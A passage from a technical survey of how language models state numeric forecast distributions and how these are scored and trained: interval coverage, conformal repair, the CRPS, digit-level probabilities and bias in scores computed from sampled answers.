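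More reasoning improved most models' coverage a little. With background information but no search, raising effort from low to high increased coverage from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, from 69.9 to 72.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and from 63.1 to 65.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78.4 per cent, and fell to 76.0 at high effort. Models generally did better with background information than with the question alone. Adding search helped the open-weight models most, but GPT-5.1's coverage with search was 74.6 per cent, lower than at any effort level without it.

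Models also responded to the level in the prompt, but not enough. The three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested gave wider intervals at 90 per cent than at 80, and wider still at 95, but the gap between stated and actual coverage grew. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had better interval scores at the higher levels. Because an honest forecaster's score gets worse as the level rises, this suggests their lower-level intervals were much too narrow. When the prompt named no level, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3 to 68.2 per cent and Opus 4.6's from 73.6 to 67.0, so their default ranges were closer to two-thirds intervals than to 90 per cent ones.

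There is little evidence on later models. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, an online post about a test on the sizes of biological groups, covers models up to Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Its author says that most differences between the largest models are noise, and roughly estimates that distinguishing Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.8 would take about 1,000 questions.

### FermiEval and the conformal repair

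Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small, cheap and now old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on estimation puzzles from school science contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions whose answers are powers of ten. For each question, the models gave a lower and an upper power of ten.

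On average, the models' 99 per cent intervals contained the answer only 65 per cent of the time, and asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often they did. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63 per cent of the answers at the 90 per cent level, 59 per cent at 95 and 64 per cent at 99. The 99 per cent intervals also scored worse than a forecast that always gives the range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, which contains every answer. That forecast would score 200 (lower is better), and the three main models scored 238, 319 and 322.

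Conformal prediction repairs such intervals after the fact, without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues used a version that works in four steps:

1. Collect the model's intervals on n calibration questions with known answers.
2. For each question, record how far the answer fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, record minus its distance to the nearer end.
3. Sort these numbers and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
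4. Add that number to the upper end of every new interval and subtract it from the lower end.

With 500 calibration questions and a 99 per cent target, the chosen number is the fifth largest. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, its number is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so the repaired interval contains the answer with probability at least 1 − α. A 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99 calibration questions. If the original intervals were too wide, the chosen number is negative and the repair narrows them.

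The repair brought coverage close to the stated level for all the main models. It lowered the average interval score from 293 to 119 at the 99 per cent level and from 29 to 22 at 90 per cent, though a score of 119 in powers of ten is still very poor. The method adds the same number of powers of ten to every interval, so the model's worst misses on other questions also widen its interval for the pennies question. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. It also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for forecasts. A correction from a calm year, for example, may be too small for a crisis. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies the same technique to the marks that language models give to texts, where that assumption is easier to meet.

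Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible whole-number answer. At the 90 per cent level, this raised coverage from 63 to 85 per cent but worsened the interval score from 27.9 to 33.3. At the 99 per cent level, it improved both.

### Do models see only part of their own uncertainty?

Epstein and colleagues call their proposed explanation for the flat coverage the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has a full distribution F for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it answers. The slice holds a fixed share β of the probability and starts at a random place. The model then reports the slice's quantiles as if they were those of F.

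The reported interval would then contain (1 − α)β of the probability. If β is 0.65, that is 59 per cent at the 90 per cent level, 62 per cent at 95 and 64 per cent at 99. GPT-4o-mini's coverage at those levels was 63, 59 and 64 per cent, which fits roughly, since each figure has a standard error of about two points. The model may instead write intervals of a habitual width that depends little on the level, a simpler explanation that fits about as well.

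Asking the same question many times would help to separate these explanations. Under the tunnel hypothesis, both ends of the interval should slide up and down together from one answer to the next. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5 per cent quantile of all the lower ends would then be the true 5 per cent quantile of F, and that the same holds for the upper ends at 95 per cent, whatever the value of β. The lower end of a 90 per cent interval, for instance, sits at a level of F that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05β and 0.05β + (1 − β). The point 5 per cent of the way along that stretch is

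0.05β + 0.05(1 − β) = 0.05.

An interval that combines the answers in this way should therefore reach about 90 per cent coverage with no calibration questions. If the model only writes intervals of habitual width, the answers will barely vary and combining them will change little. The paper does not report this experiment. A failure would be hard to interpret, since F may be wrong, but a success would be good evidence for the hypothesis and would provide a remedy that takes little compute at the 90 per cent level. At 99 per cent the method needs the 0.5 per cent quantile of the lower ends, which takes hundreds of answers per question to estimate.

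### Training on these scores

Researchers have trained language models on the quantile score with ordinary supervised learning. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs several quantiles, and minimises their average quantile score. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses the same loss to train small probes that read a model's internal state and predict the quantiles of the answers it would give if sampled. For Llama-3-8B, the probes' 90 per cent intervals had coverage between 90.4 and 91.8 per cent. The loss can therefore recover the spread of a model's own answers, though those answers may still be far from the truth.

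No one has yet used these scores in reinforcement learning to reward intervals that a language model writes, though some work comes close. Qin and Andriushchenko propose their logarithmic interval score as a reward but do not train on it. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) trains language models to predict numbers, with the CRPS as the reward. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) includes a weighted interval score in its reward, along with five other terms for properties such as coverage and length, but its model works on tables of data.

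Extra terms like these can make the best report differ from the honest one. For a normally distributed quantity, if a training reward added a bonus of one standard deviation whenever the outcome fell inside a 90 per cent interval, the best interval would cover about 91 per cent. This distortion is small, and a designer who wants to correct a model's overconfidence might accept it.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would do much more harm. Suppose the rollouts for a question state 90 per cent intervals with the same centre and slightly different widths. When the outcome falls inside them all, each extra unit of width loses 1 point. When it falls outside them all, each extra unit gains 9 points, because the nearer end moves half a unit closer to the outcome, which gains 10 points at 20 per unit of distance, and the added width loses 1. These effects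 balance when the interval has a 90 per cent chance of containing the outcome, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The division cancels the factor of 9, because the rewards vary nine times as much when the outcome falls outside. The pushes to widen and to narrow are then equally strong, so they balance at 50 per cent coverage, whatever level the prompt requests. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing avoids this, as it does for yes/no forecasts.

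## Ways a model that writes text can state a distribution

Every score described so far needs a distribution, which a language model can supply in several ways. It can write one in its answer, as probabilities, quantiles or the parameters of a curve. It can answer the same question many times with a single number, and those answers form a distribution. Each number also has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its digits. The model computes those digit probabilities from an internal state that a researcher can read directly. These distributions can differ a great deal, so anyone who scores or trains a model has to decide which one to treat as its forecast.

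Next month's inflation figure can serve as a test question for all of these methods. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the government cuts fuel taxes before the month begins. With the cut, inflation follows a normal distribution with mean 3.0 per cent and standard deviation 0.2. Without it, the mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation 0.3. A model that accounts for both cases should report a distribution with two peaks. Suppose the government then doesn't cut the taxes, and inflation is 4.1 per cent.

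### Writing the distribution in the answer

With ranges half a point wide, the model writes six probabilities:

| Below 2.5 | 2.5–3.0 | 3.0–3.5 | 3.5–4.0 | 4.0–4.5 | 4.5 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The multiclass scores and the ranked probability score apply directly to ranges. Ranges can show any feature wider than they are, including the dip between 3.5 and 4.0, but badly chosen ranges lose detail. If the top range had begun at 3.5, a single probability of 0.30 would have replaced the whole second peak. Finer ranges take more text, and the 200 bins that Metaculus uses would need about a thousand tokens, with many chances for error. Even here the rounded probabilities add up to 1.01, so a program has to divide each one by the total.

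A model can also state quantiles, which need no ranges. At the 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent levels the model writes 2.71, 2.93, 3.11, 3.91 and 4.49, and each number gets a quantile score. These five numbers don't show the dip. Joining them with straight lines puts 9 per cent of the probability between 3.5 and 3.8, where the model's distribution has 3 per cent. More levels would show the dip, but the model would have to write more numbers and the quantiles would have more chances to cross.

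The model can also write the parameters of a mixture, which is a weighted sum of simple distributions. Here it needs only a weight, a mean and a standard deviation for each scenario. The cumulative curve is then

F(x) = 0.7 Φ((x − 3.0)/0.2) + 0.3 Φ((x − 4.2)/0.3),

and a program can read any quantile or probability from it, such as 0.22 for "at least 4.0 per cent". The CRPS has a closed form too. Let A(m, s) be the average absolute value of a normal quantity with mean m and standard deviation s, which is m(2Φ(m/s) − 1) + 2sφ(m/s). The expected-distance form of the CRPS then gives

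CRPS = Σ w_i A(y − μ_i, σ_i) − ½ Σ Σ w_i w_j A(μ_i − μ_j, √(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where w_i, μ_i and σ_i are the weight, mean and standard deviation of component i. For an outcome of 4.1 this comes to 0.846 − 0.323 = 0.523.

A mixture states this belief exactly in six numbers, but only because the belief has the right form. Its parameters are also easy to get wrong. If the model wrote 0.03 instead of 0.3 for the second standard deviation, its log score would worsen from 0.97 to 4.17, while its CRPS on this outcome would improve slightly, to 0.49. The CRPS also gives a model little reason to write two peaks. A single normal distribution with the same overall mean and spread has an expected CRPS of 0.343, against 0.323 for the mixture. Under the log score, the single normal is worse by about 0.38, a much larger loss.

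Scores from different forms of forecast are not comparable, even when the forecasts express the same belief. When the outcome is 4.1, the ranked probability score times the width of the ranges is 0.61, twice the average quantile score is 0.41, and the CRPS of the mixture is 0.52. Comparing a model that writes ranges fairly with one that writes quantiles requires converting both forecasts to cumulative curves first.

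The model can also write parameters for each piece of evidence, which a formula then combines into a forecast. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show the model one item of evidence at a time and ask what value that item suggests and how strongly. A program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these judgments with a starting distribution and reads quantiles from the result. Given the same evidence, this method beat a single overall forecast on most measures of accuracy and calibration. Anyone can also remove one item and recompute the forecast to see how much that item mattered.

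For numbers, the combined distribution is a single normal curve, which is a weakness when sources disagree. Suppose the starting distribution has mean 3.2 and standard deviation 0.5, one source points to 3.0 and another to 4.2, each with standard deviation 0.3. Bayes' rule weights each value by one over its variance, which gives a mean of 3.54 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The forecast then puts the most probability on values near 3.54, which neither source points to. Chen and colleagues add weights and discard values more than four standard deviations from the starting mean, but 4.2 is only two away, so it would be kept.

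### Mantic's curves over event dates

The most developed system of this kind belongs to the forecasting company Mantic, whose researchers describe it in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. It answers questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". Research agents first search for relevant information and summarise it into a prompt. A prediction model then reasons about the question and uses special tools to write a mixture distribution for when the event will next occur. The model chooses the number of components, their parameters and their weights, and is instructed to use components that represent different scenarios. A program takes the value of the cumulative curve at the question's deadline as the probability of the event.

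As an illustration, suppose a model gives a weight of 0.3 to a crisis in which the event takes 60 days on average, and 0.7 to a calm scenario in which it takes 1,000. If both waiting times are exponential and the deadline is 90 days away, the probability is

0.3 (1 − e^(−90/60)) + 0.7 (1 − e^(−90/1000)) = 0.233 + 0.060 = 0.29.

One advantage is consistency. The same curve gives a probability for every deadline, and a later deadline can never get a lower one.

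Mantic's researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025, all after the model's knowledge cutoff. They ran the research phase once per question and stored the prompts. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and did not divide by the standard deviation. The reward was the Brier score of the probability at the deadline. Training was more stable with this reward than with the log score. The researchers think this may be because the Brier score is bounded, which makes the updates less noisy. They also corrected for small differences between the token probabilities computed by the sampling and training software, which bias the updates. Batches larger than 64 tended to destabilise training.

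The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Its baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so a 50 per cent forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the other frontier models in the comparison. This is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes from 0.65 to 0.69. Always answering 18.8 per cent, the share of comparable questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3.

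Without the research and the mixture tools, training added only about 3 points, and the model never reached the score that the full system had before training. Because this comparison removes both at once, it doesn't show how much the mixture contributed. The training questions run half a year past the end of the test tournament, so the model could have learned facts about the test period from them. Any such leak probably had a small effect, because the training updates reinforce the model's own output and not the research text in the prompt.

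The trained model's forecasts also helped when combined with other models' forecasts. On the test questions, the best ensemble of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Although the model writes a whole curve, the reward depends only on the probability at the deadline, for which it is strictly proper. The mixture with the crisis scenario and a single exponential waiting time with a mean of about 260 days both give 0.29 at 90 days, so they earn the same reward, even though they give very different probabilities for next week and next year. A score that uses the date of the event, such as the CRPS, would depend on the whole curve, but many of the events will not have happened by the time of training. Mantic's researchers say they are already training on numerical and multiple-choice questions, but the post reports no results for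 either.

### Repeated sampling of single answers

A researcher can ask a model "What will the figure be?" many times and treat the answers as draws from its forecast distribution. The researcher can then score them with the expected-distance form of the CRPS, replacing the expectations with averages over the answers. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does this with ten runs per question and finds that three language models score better than three models built for time series.

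Samples can in principle represent a distribution of any shape, but each one requires a complete output. For the inflation question, if ten samples were drawn independently from the intended distribution, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that none came from the 4.2 scenario. The standard error of the estimated probability of 4.0 per cent or more would be 0.13 with ten samples and still 0.04 with 100. Samples are especially poor for rare events, since ten draws can only give a probability of zero or at least 0.1.

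A bigger problem is that the answers may hardly vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw one outcome per call from a distribution given in the prompt, and repeated each request 200 times. When two outcomes had probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, the model gave the more likely one every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent of calls.

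The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. Across five tasks, eight prompts that asked for one sample per call had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52, and the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning had the lowest. When the model instead described the distribution in a single call, the distance was 0.03.

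Training to follow instructions seems to be a large part of the cause. In three model families, the instruction-trained versions averaged distances of 0.34 to 0.54, compared with about 0.20 for the base versions. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released the model from every training stage, the distance rose at each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 for the final one. Further training of a Qwen model on computer code did not have this effect.

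If the same thing happened with inflation, every answer might be 3.0. The sampled distribution would then have no spread, and its CRPS would equal its absolute error of 1.1, about twice the written mixture's 0.52. Averaged over the model's own beliefs, the CRPS would be 0.47 for the single value and 0.32 for the mixture.

Sampled answers can vary little even when the model has learned something about its uncertainty. Someone asked for one number should give their best guess, which would sensibly be the same each time. The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, and lowering it narrows the distribution without changing anything the model has learned. The model therefore needs training before the spread of its answers can be read as a forecast. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* attempts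 this by rewarding each rollout for how it changes the distribution that all the rollouts form.

### Probabilities of digits

A model writes a number one token at a time, and the probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If inflation can range from 0.00 to 9.99 per cent, the model can write it in hundredths of a point as three digits, from 000 to 999. The probability of 4.10 is the probability that the first digit is 4, times the probability of 1 after 4, times the probability of 0 after 41. The thousand products add up to one, so the model already defines a complete distribution over these values without writing it out.

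This form can express any shape the grid allows, including two peaks, a gap or a spike on a round value, without extra text. However, it needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. It also needs a fixed number format, because "3.5" and "3.50" are different strings for the same figure, and some models store several digits as one token. The score for an interval or a CRPS requires the total probability of many numbers, and adding up their probabilities one at a time would be slow on a fine grid.

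*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes this difficulty with a method called boundary marginalization. The method requires all numbers to have the same count of digits, with the most significant first. Any number below a threshold then has a smaller digit than the threshold at the first position where the two differ. The probabilities of all possible sequences of later digits add up to one, so the program can ignore those digits.

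The probability that inflation is between 3.45 and 4.25 per cent is the total probability of the 81 numbers from 345 to 425. Suppose the model's digit probabilities roughly match the two scenarios. The first digit is 2 with probability 0.35, 3 with probability 0.43 and 4 with probability 0.22. After a 3, the next digit is 4 with probability 0.03 and 5 or higher with probability 0.18. After 34, the last digit is 5 or higher with probability 0.4. After a 4, the next digit is 0 or 1 with probability 0.34 and 2 with probability 0.18. After 42, the last digit is 5 or lower with probability 0.6.

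| Numbers | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 345 to 349 | 0.43 × 0.03 × 0.4 | 0.005 |
| 350 to 399 | 0.43 × 0.18 | 0.077 |
| 400 to 419 | 0.22 × 0.34 | 0.075 |
| 420 to 425 | 0.22 × 0.18 × 0.6 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.181 |

The program needs the next-digit probabilities only at the points the model would pass through in writing the endpoints, 345 and 425. These are the start and the points after 3, 34, 4 and 42, so the program never looks at what the model would write after 35 or 41. It feeds each endpoint's digits to the model as if the model had written them, and reads off the next-digit probabilities in one pass.

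A one-sided probability needs only one path. The chance of at most 4.25 per cent is 0.88, the sum of 0.35 and 0.43 for the numbers that begin with 2 or 3, and 0.075 and 0.024 from the last two rows of numbers. With d digits, a cumulative probability needs at most d next-digit distributions and an interval needs at most 2d, however many numbers lie inside it. The program can also find a quantile one digit at a time, each time taking the first digit at which the cumulative probability reaches the required level.

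### Training on intervals and bounds

The same calculation lets a model learn from inexact outcomes. A published figure of 3.5 per cent may stand for anything from 3.45 up to 3.55, and a drug test may show only that a concentration exceeded the highest one tried. Yan and colleagues train the model with the log score of the set of numbers compatible with the report, which is the negative logarithm of their total probability. When the outcome is exact, this is the ordinary log score.

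The usual alternative is to replace the report with one number, such as 350 for "3.5". The model then learns that inflation tends to end in a zero, but only because of the replacement rule. The log score of the interval depends on the total probability the model gives to 345 through 354, however the model divides it within that range. If the report covers 440 to 449, the gradient update pushes the model to write 4 and then 4, and gives no direct target for the last digit.

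Yan and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two peaks whose positions depended on the input. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 examples and varied the share of exact labels; the rest were rounded or gave only an upper or lower bound. The error is the integrated squared gap between the model's cumulative curve and the true one, which equals the amount by which the expected CRPS exceeds its best possible value. The table gives this error in thousandths, averaged over three training runs.

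| Share of exact labels | Log score of the interval | Exact labels only | One number in place of each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8 | | 34.1 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 5.2 | 12.3 |

The error was 3.8 when every label was exact. The rounded and one-sided labels were therefore nearly as useful as exact ones, and replacing them with single numbers gave worse results than discarding them.

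The gains on real data were smaller. In measurements of how strongly compounds block a heart ion channel, about 30 per cent of the training reports were bounds. Training on the intervals gave an average log score of 4.68 over all test reports, against 5.08 for training on exact reports only. But on the exact test reports alone, the model trained only on exact reports did better, with a CRPS of 0.436 against 0.473. Most of the bounds come from compounds too weak to measure, so the exactly measured compounds are a selected group, which a model trained only on them probably fits better.

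They also predicted the running times of GPU kernels, using artificial timeouts that hid 45 per cent of the training outcomes. Compared with training only on the exact times, the interval method lowered the CRPS by 7 per cent in milliseconds and by 10 per cent on a logarithmic scale. It also lowered the Brier score for forecasts of whether a kernel would exceed a time budget from 0.155 to 0.128. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed similar gains in CRPS.

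### A CRPS gradient without sampled answers

Because a single path gives a cumulative probability, Yan and colleagues can also train directly on the CRPS. At each update, they pick a few thresholds at random. For each one, they square the difference between the model's cumulative probability and the outcome's step function, then divide by the probability of picking that threshold. This gives an unbiased estimate of the full CRPS and its gradient, because the random choice doesn't depend on the model.

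If inflation turns out to be 4.10, the target cumulative probability is 0 at a threshold of 3.50 and 1 at a threshold of 4.25. The stated probabilities there are about 0.70 and 0.88. The gradient at each threshold is twice the gap between the stated probability and the target, times the gradient of the stated probability, so the update pushes the curve down at 3.50 with a strength of 1.40 and up at 4.25 with a strength of 0.24.

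An estimate of the same gradient from sampled numbers would also be unbiased, but Yan and colleagues prove that its variance is never lower than that of the direct gradient at the same thresholds. The direct gradient requires no rollouts, so it avoids the noise that GRPO has to average out.

On artificial data with exact labels, a model trained on the ordinary log score reached a test CRPS of 0.2165, about 1.5 per cent better than the 0.2197 of a model trained directly on the CRPS, using two of the 9,999 thresholds per example. The log-score model also had a smaller error in the cumulative curve, at 3.4 thousandths against 5.8, and reached its best validation score after about 800 updates, compared with about 2,000 for the CRPS model. A likely reason is that the log score trains the model on every digit of the outcome at every step, whereas two thresholds give little information about where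 between them the outcome fell.

With a 256-token prompt, the method's update time barely changed as the grid grew from a hundred numbers to a million. Each update took about 0.87 to 0.89 seconds, roughly 10 per cent longer than with the ordinary log score. With 1,024-token prompts the extra time was nearer 45 per cent, because the implementation processes the prompt once for each of the two paths.

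### After a chain of reasoning

In these experiments the number follows the prompt immediately. Most forecasting models reason first, and the digit probabilities at the end then depend on what the reasoning concluded. Suppose a model's reasoning settles on one scenario, reaching "the tax cut will pass" in 70 per cent of rollouts and "the cut will fail" in the rest. After the first conclusion, the digits might give only the peak at 3.0, and after the second only the peak at 4.2. Neither is the model's full forecast, which averages over every chain of reasoning c that the model might write:

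P(x) = Σ P(c) P(x | c).

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) similarly defines the probability a model gives an outcome as the total probability of all responses that state it. There are too many possible chains of reasoning to list, so researchers sample some, read the digit probabilities after each and average them.

If the digits after each chain give a distribution with a single peak, averaging the distributions before scoring lowers the expected CRPS from 0.515, the average when each chain is scored separately, to 0.323. Reading the digit probabilities is only slightly more precise than counting the sampled answers, however. With ten rollouts, the estimated probability of 4.0 per cent or more has a standard error of 0.11 from the digit probabilities and 0.13 from counting. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which scenario the reasoning picks, and the digit probabilities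 after a chain don't measure that. If the reasoning kept both scenarios open, a single chain would be enough.

The choice also affects what a model learns from the reward. If the reward scores each rollout's digits separately, the model does best by stating the whole two-peaked forecast after every chain, provided the chains differ only by chance and carry no extra information about the outcome. If the reward scores the average, the model can forecast a single scenario after each chain, as long as the scenarios appear in the right proportions across chains. Scoring rollouts separately is more useful for someone who will read only one answer.

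A written distribution also depends on the reasoning the model wrote before it, so two rollouts on the same question can end in different mixtures. Averaging their curves usually helps because of this variation, as it did for the ensemble of seven forecasts that Turtel and colleagues used for yes/no questions.

### Probes on the internal state

A model computes the next token's probabilities from an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The probes in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* take this state as input at the end of the prompt, before the model writes the first digit, and predict seven quantiles of the model's sampled answers.

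In the main experiments, Llama-2-7B continues a series of numbers. The researchers trained a probe on the states of the model's last eight layers, using 100 sampled continuations of each series as targets. A single network would do poorly on values ranging from below 1 to 10,000, so the probe first classifies the order of magnitude and then predicts the number on that scale. Its predicted spread between the 25 and 75 per cent quantiles closely tracked the spread of the samples. In a related test, a probe that predicted the average answer was about as accurate on the true next value as the average of 20 to 25 samples, and it needed much less computation.

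For the inflation question, such a probe would return seven numbers, which, like written quantiles, would not show the dip. It needs access to the model's internals, and each model needs a new probe. It also doesn't transfer well. Nominal 90 per cent intervals contained 88.5 per cent of the model's samples when the training and test series came from the same collection of real datasets, 82.1 per cent on datasets not used to train the probe, and 67.7 per cent when the researchers had trained it only on artificial series.

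Those figures measure agreement with the model's own samples. If the samples are always 3.0, a perfect probe gives a distribution with no spread. Training the probe on actual outcomes with the quantile score would avoid this, but the probe would then be a forecasting model itself, like the price predictor that replaces the output layer. The probe also uses the model's state before any reasoning, so it can't account for reasoning that changes the model's answer unless its training targets come from complete rollouts.

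### Whether the distributions agree

If a model writes its answer immediately at temperature 1, its sampled answers are draws from its token probabilities, so the two differ only by sampling noise. The distribution the model writes when asked to describe it differs from both by much more.

Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could describe a distribution much better than it could sample from it. On five common families of distribution, it stated the right family and parameters for 90 to 100 per cent of the targets, but its samples had median total variation distances of 0.37 to 0.82 beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. When told to flip a coin with a 0.5 per cent chance of heads, the model gave heads a token probability of 67.8 per cent. The best method that needed no training removed only 19 per cent of the error, and larger models without further training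 did no better. Skewed token probabilities are also the cause in the results of Jang and colleagues, where they favoured one option over the next by odds of more than a million to one on some targets.

These tests make written distributions look too good, because the prompt states the target and the model can describe it by doing little more than copying. A better test uses facts the model must already know. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with real answers to 100 American opinion-survey questions. When the model described the distribution of answers in one call, its total variation distance from the real distribution was 0.22. When it answered as 100 simulated respondents one at a time, the distance was 0.46. In 57 per cent of the cases they repeated, the simulated person gave the same answer all 50 times.

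*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites a study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that found the same ranking. Written distributions matched human opinions better than token probabilities did, and better than 30 draws that the model wrote in one go. The paper adds that token probabilities are usually much too concentrated on a few answers.

With numbers, the reverse can happen. On the FermiEval puzzles, GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities showed more uncertainty than its written intervals. Part of the extra width comes from how Epstein and colleagues built the token-based intervals. They added whole numbers to a set, starting with the most probable, until the set's total probability reached the required level. They then used the full range from its lowest to its highest member, including any gaps. They could run the test only on GPT-4o-mini, the one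 model with enough token probabilities available.

Researchers disagree about how far token probabilities should count as a model's beliefs. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against basing probabilistic predictions about the world on them. A language model is a distribution over strings of text, and what its outputs can mean depends on how it is trained and how text is generated from it. A high probability for "3.0" might show only that people often write that figure. This objection is strongest for an off-the-shelf model. It is weaker for a model whose digit probabilities have been trained on real outcomes with a proper score, as Yan and colleagues do, because the probabilities that score best on average are then the chances of the outcomes.

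There may also be a limit to which distributions prompting alone can produce. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make a model's next-token probabilities match a target distribution. Targets with very little or very much uncertainty were easier to match than those in between. A forecast for the first digit of inflation, with 0.35 on 2, 0.43 on 3 and 0.22 on 4, is in between.

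Measurement choices can also create or hide disagreement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence a model states with one computed from the tokens of the same answer, and warns that each choice in the comparison can change the result. Its token score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so answers don't score lower just for being long. This is reasonable for confidence in one answer but wrong for a distribution over numbers. If a number's three digits have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.34, but the probability of the number is their product, 0.04. The geometric means for all the numbers on a grid also don't add up to one.

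No published study seems to compare written, sampled and digit-level distributions from one model on the same numeric forecasts. The survey results favour written distributions for instruction-tuned models without further training, but opinion surveys offer only a few fixed answers, and the models' written numeric intervals are known to be too narrow. A useful test would have one model answer the same resolved numeric questions in all three forms. It would average the digit probabilities over many chains of reasoning and score every distribution with the CRPS.

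## Scores computed from sampled answers, and their bias

A model that answers with a single number can still express uncertainty through the spread of its answers over repeated runs. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, so training could compare that spread with the outcome without generating more text. However, a reward that grades each answer separately removes the spread, and the most obvious way to score the whole group shrinks it.

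### Why scoring each answer alone removes the spread

Suppose each rollout's reward depends only on its own answer and the outcome. Let P(x) be the probability that the model answers x, and r(x) the average reward for that answer over the possible outcomes. The expected reward is then

Σ P(x) r(x).

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the model does best by always giving the answer x with the highest expected reward r(x). The reward formula only determines which answer that is. Under squared error, the expected loss for x is (x − μ)² plus the outcome's variance, where μ is the outcome's mean, so the best answer is the mean. Under absolute error it is the median, and under a reward for correctness it is the most likely answer.

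The inflation question from the previous section shows the difference. It has a 0.7 chance of the peak at 3.0 per cent and a 0.3 chance of the peak at 4.2 per cent.

| Reward for each answer | Best answer | Result of always giving it | Result of sampling from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared error | 3.36 (mean) | squared error 0.36 | squared error 0.71 |
| Minus the absolute error | 3.11 (median) | absolute error 0.46 | absolute error 0.65 |
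| 1 if right to one decimal place | 3.0 (most likely) | right 14% of the time | right 8% of the time |

All three rewards penalise a model for sampling answers from its actual forecast distribution. Squared error also pulls every answer to 3.36, which fits neither scenario. Puri and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning can in practice leave a model with most of its probability on a single output.

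### Plug-in and fair estimates

The alternative is to score the group's answers together as one forecast. Replacing the expectations in the expected-distance form of the CRPS with averages over K answers x₁, …, x_K gives the plug-in estimate:

plug-in CRPS = (1/K) Σ |x_k − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |x_k − x_l|.

The double sum runs over all K² ordered pairs. The formula gives the exact CRPS of a forecast that puts probability 1/K on each of the K answers, but on average it is higher than the CRPS of the distribution that produced them. In K of the K² pairs, an answer is paired with itself and the distance is zero. The other K(K − 1) pairs have an expected distance of E|X − X′|. The second term therefore averages

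((K − 1)/(2K)) E|X − X′|

instead of ½ E|X − X′|, and the plug-in score is too high by the difference, E|X − X′|/(2K).

The fair estimate leaves out the pairs of an answer with itself and divides by the number that remain:

fair CRPS = (1/K) Σ |x_k − y| − (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σ Σ |x_k − x_l|.

The fair score's expected value equals the CRPS of the model's distribution for any number of sampled answers K ≥ 2. Suppose four rollouts answer 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 4.2, and inflation turns out to be 4.1. The average distance to the outcome is 0.825, and the six pairwise distances add up to 4.1. The plug-in score is 0.825 − 8.2/32 = 0.569, and the fair score is 0.825 − 8.2/24 = 0.483. The exact CRPS of the two-peaked distribution, 0.523, lies between them. The fair score can still be well off for any one set of answers.

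Because of this bias, comparing plug-in scores computed from different numbers of answers also favours the model with more answers. An honest forecaster's expected CRPS is half of E|X − X′|, and its expected plug-in score from K answers is 1 + 1/K times as large. The plug-in score is therefore 25 per cent worse on average with four answers, but only 1 per cent worse with 100.

### How much the plug-in score narrows a forecast

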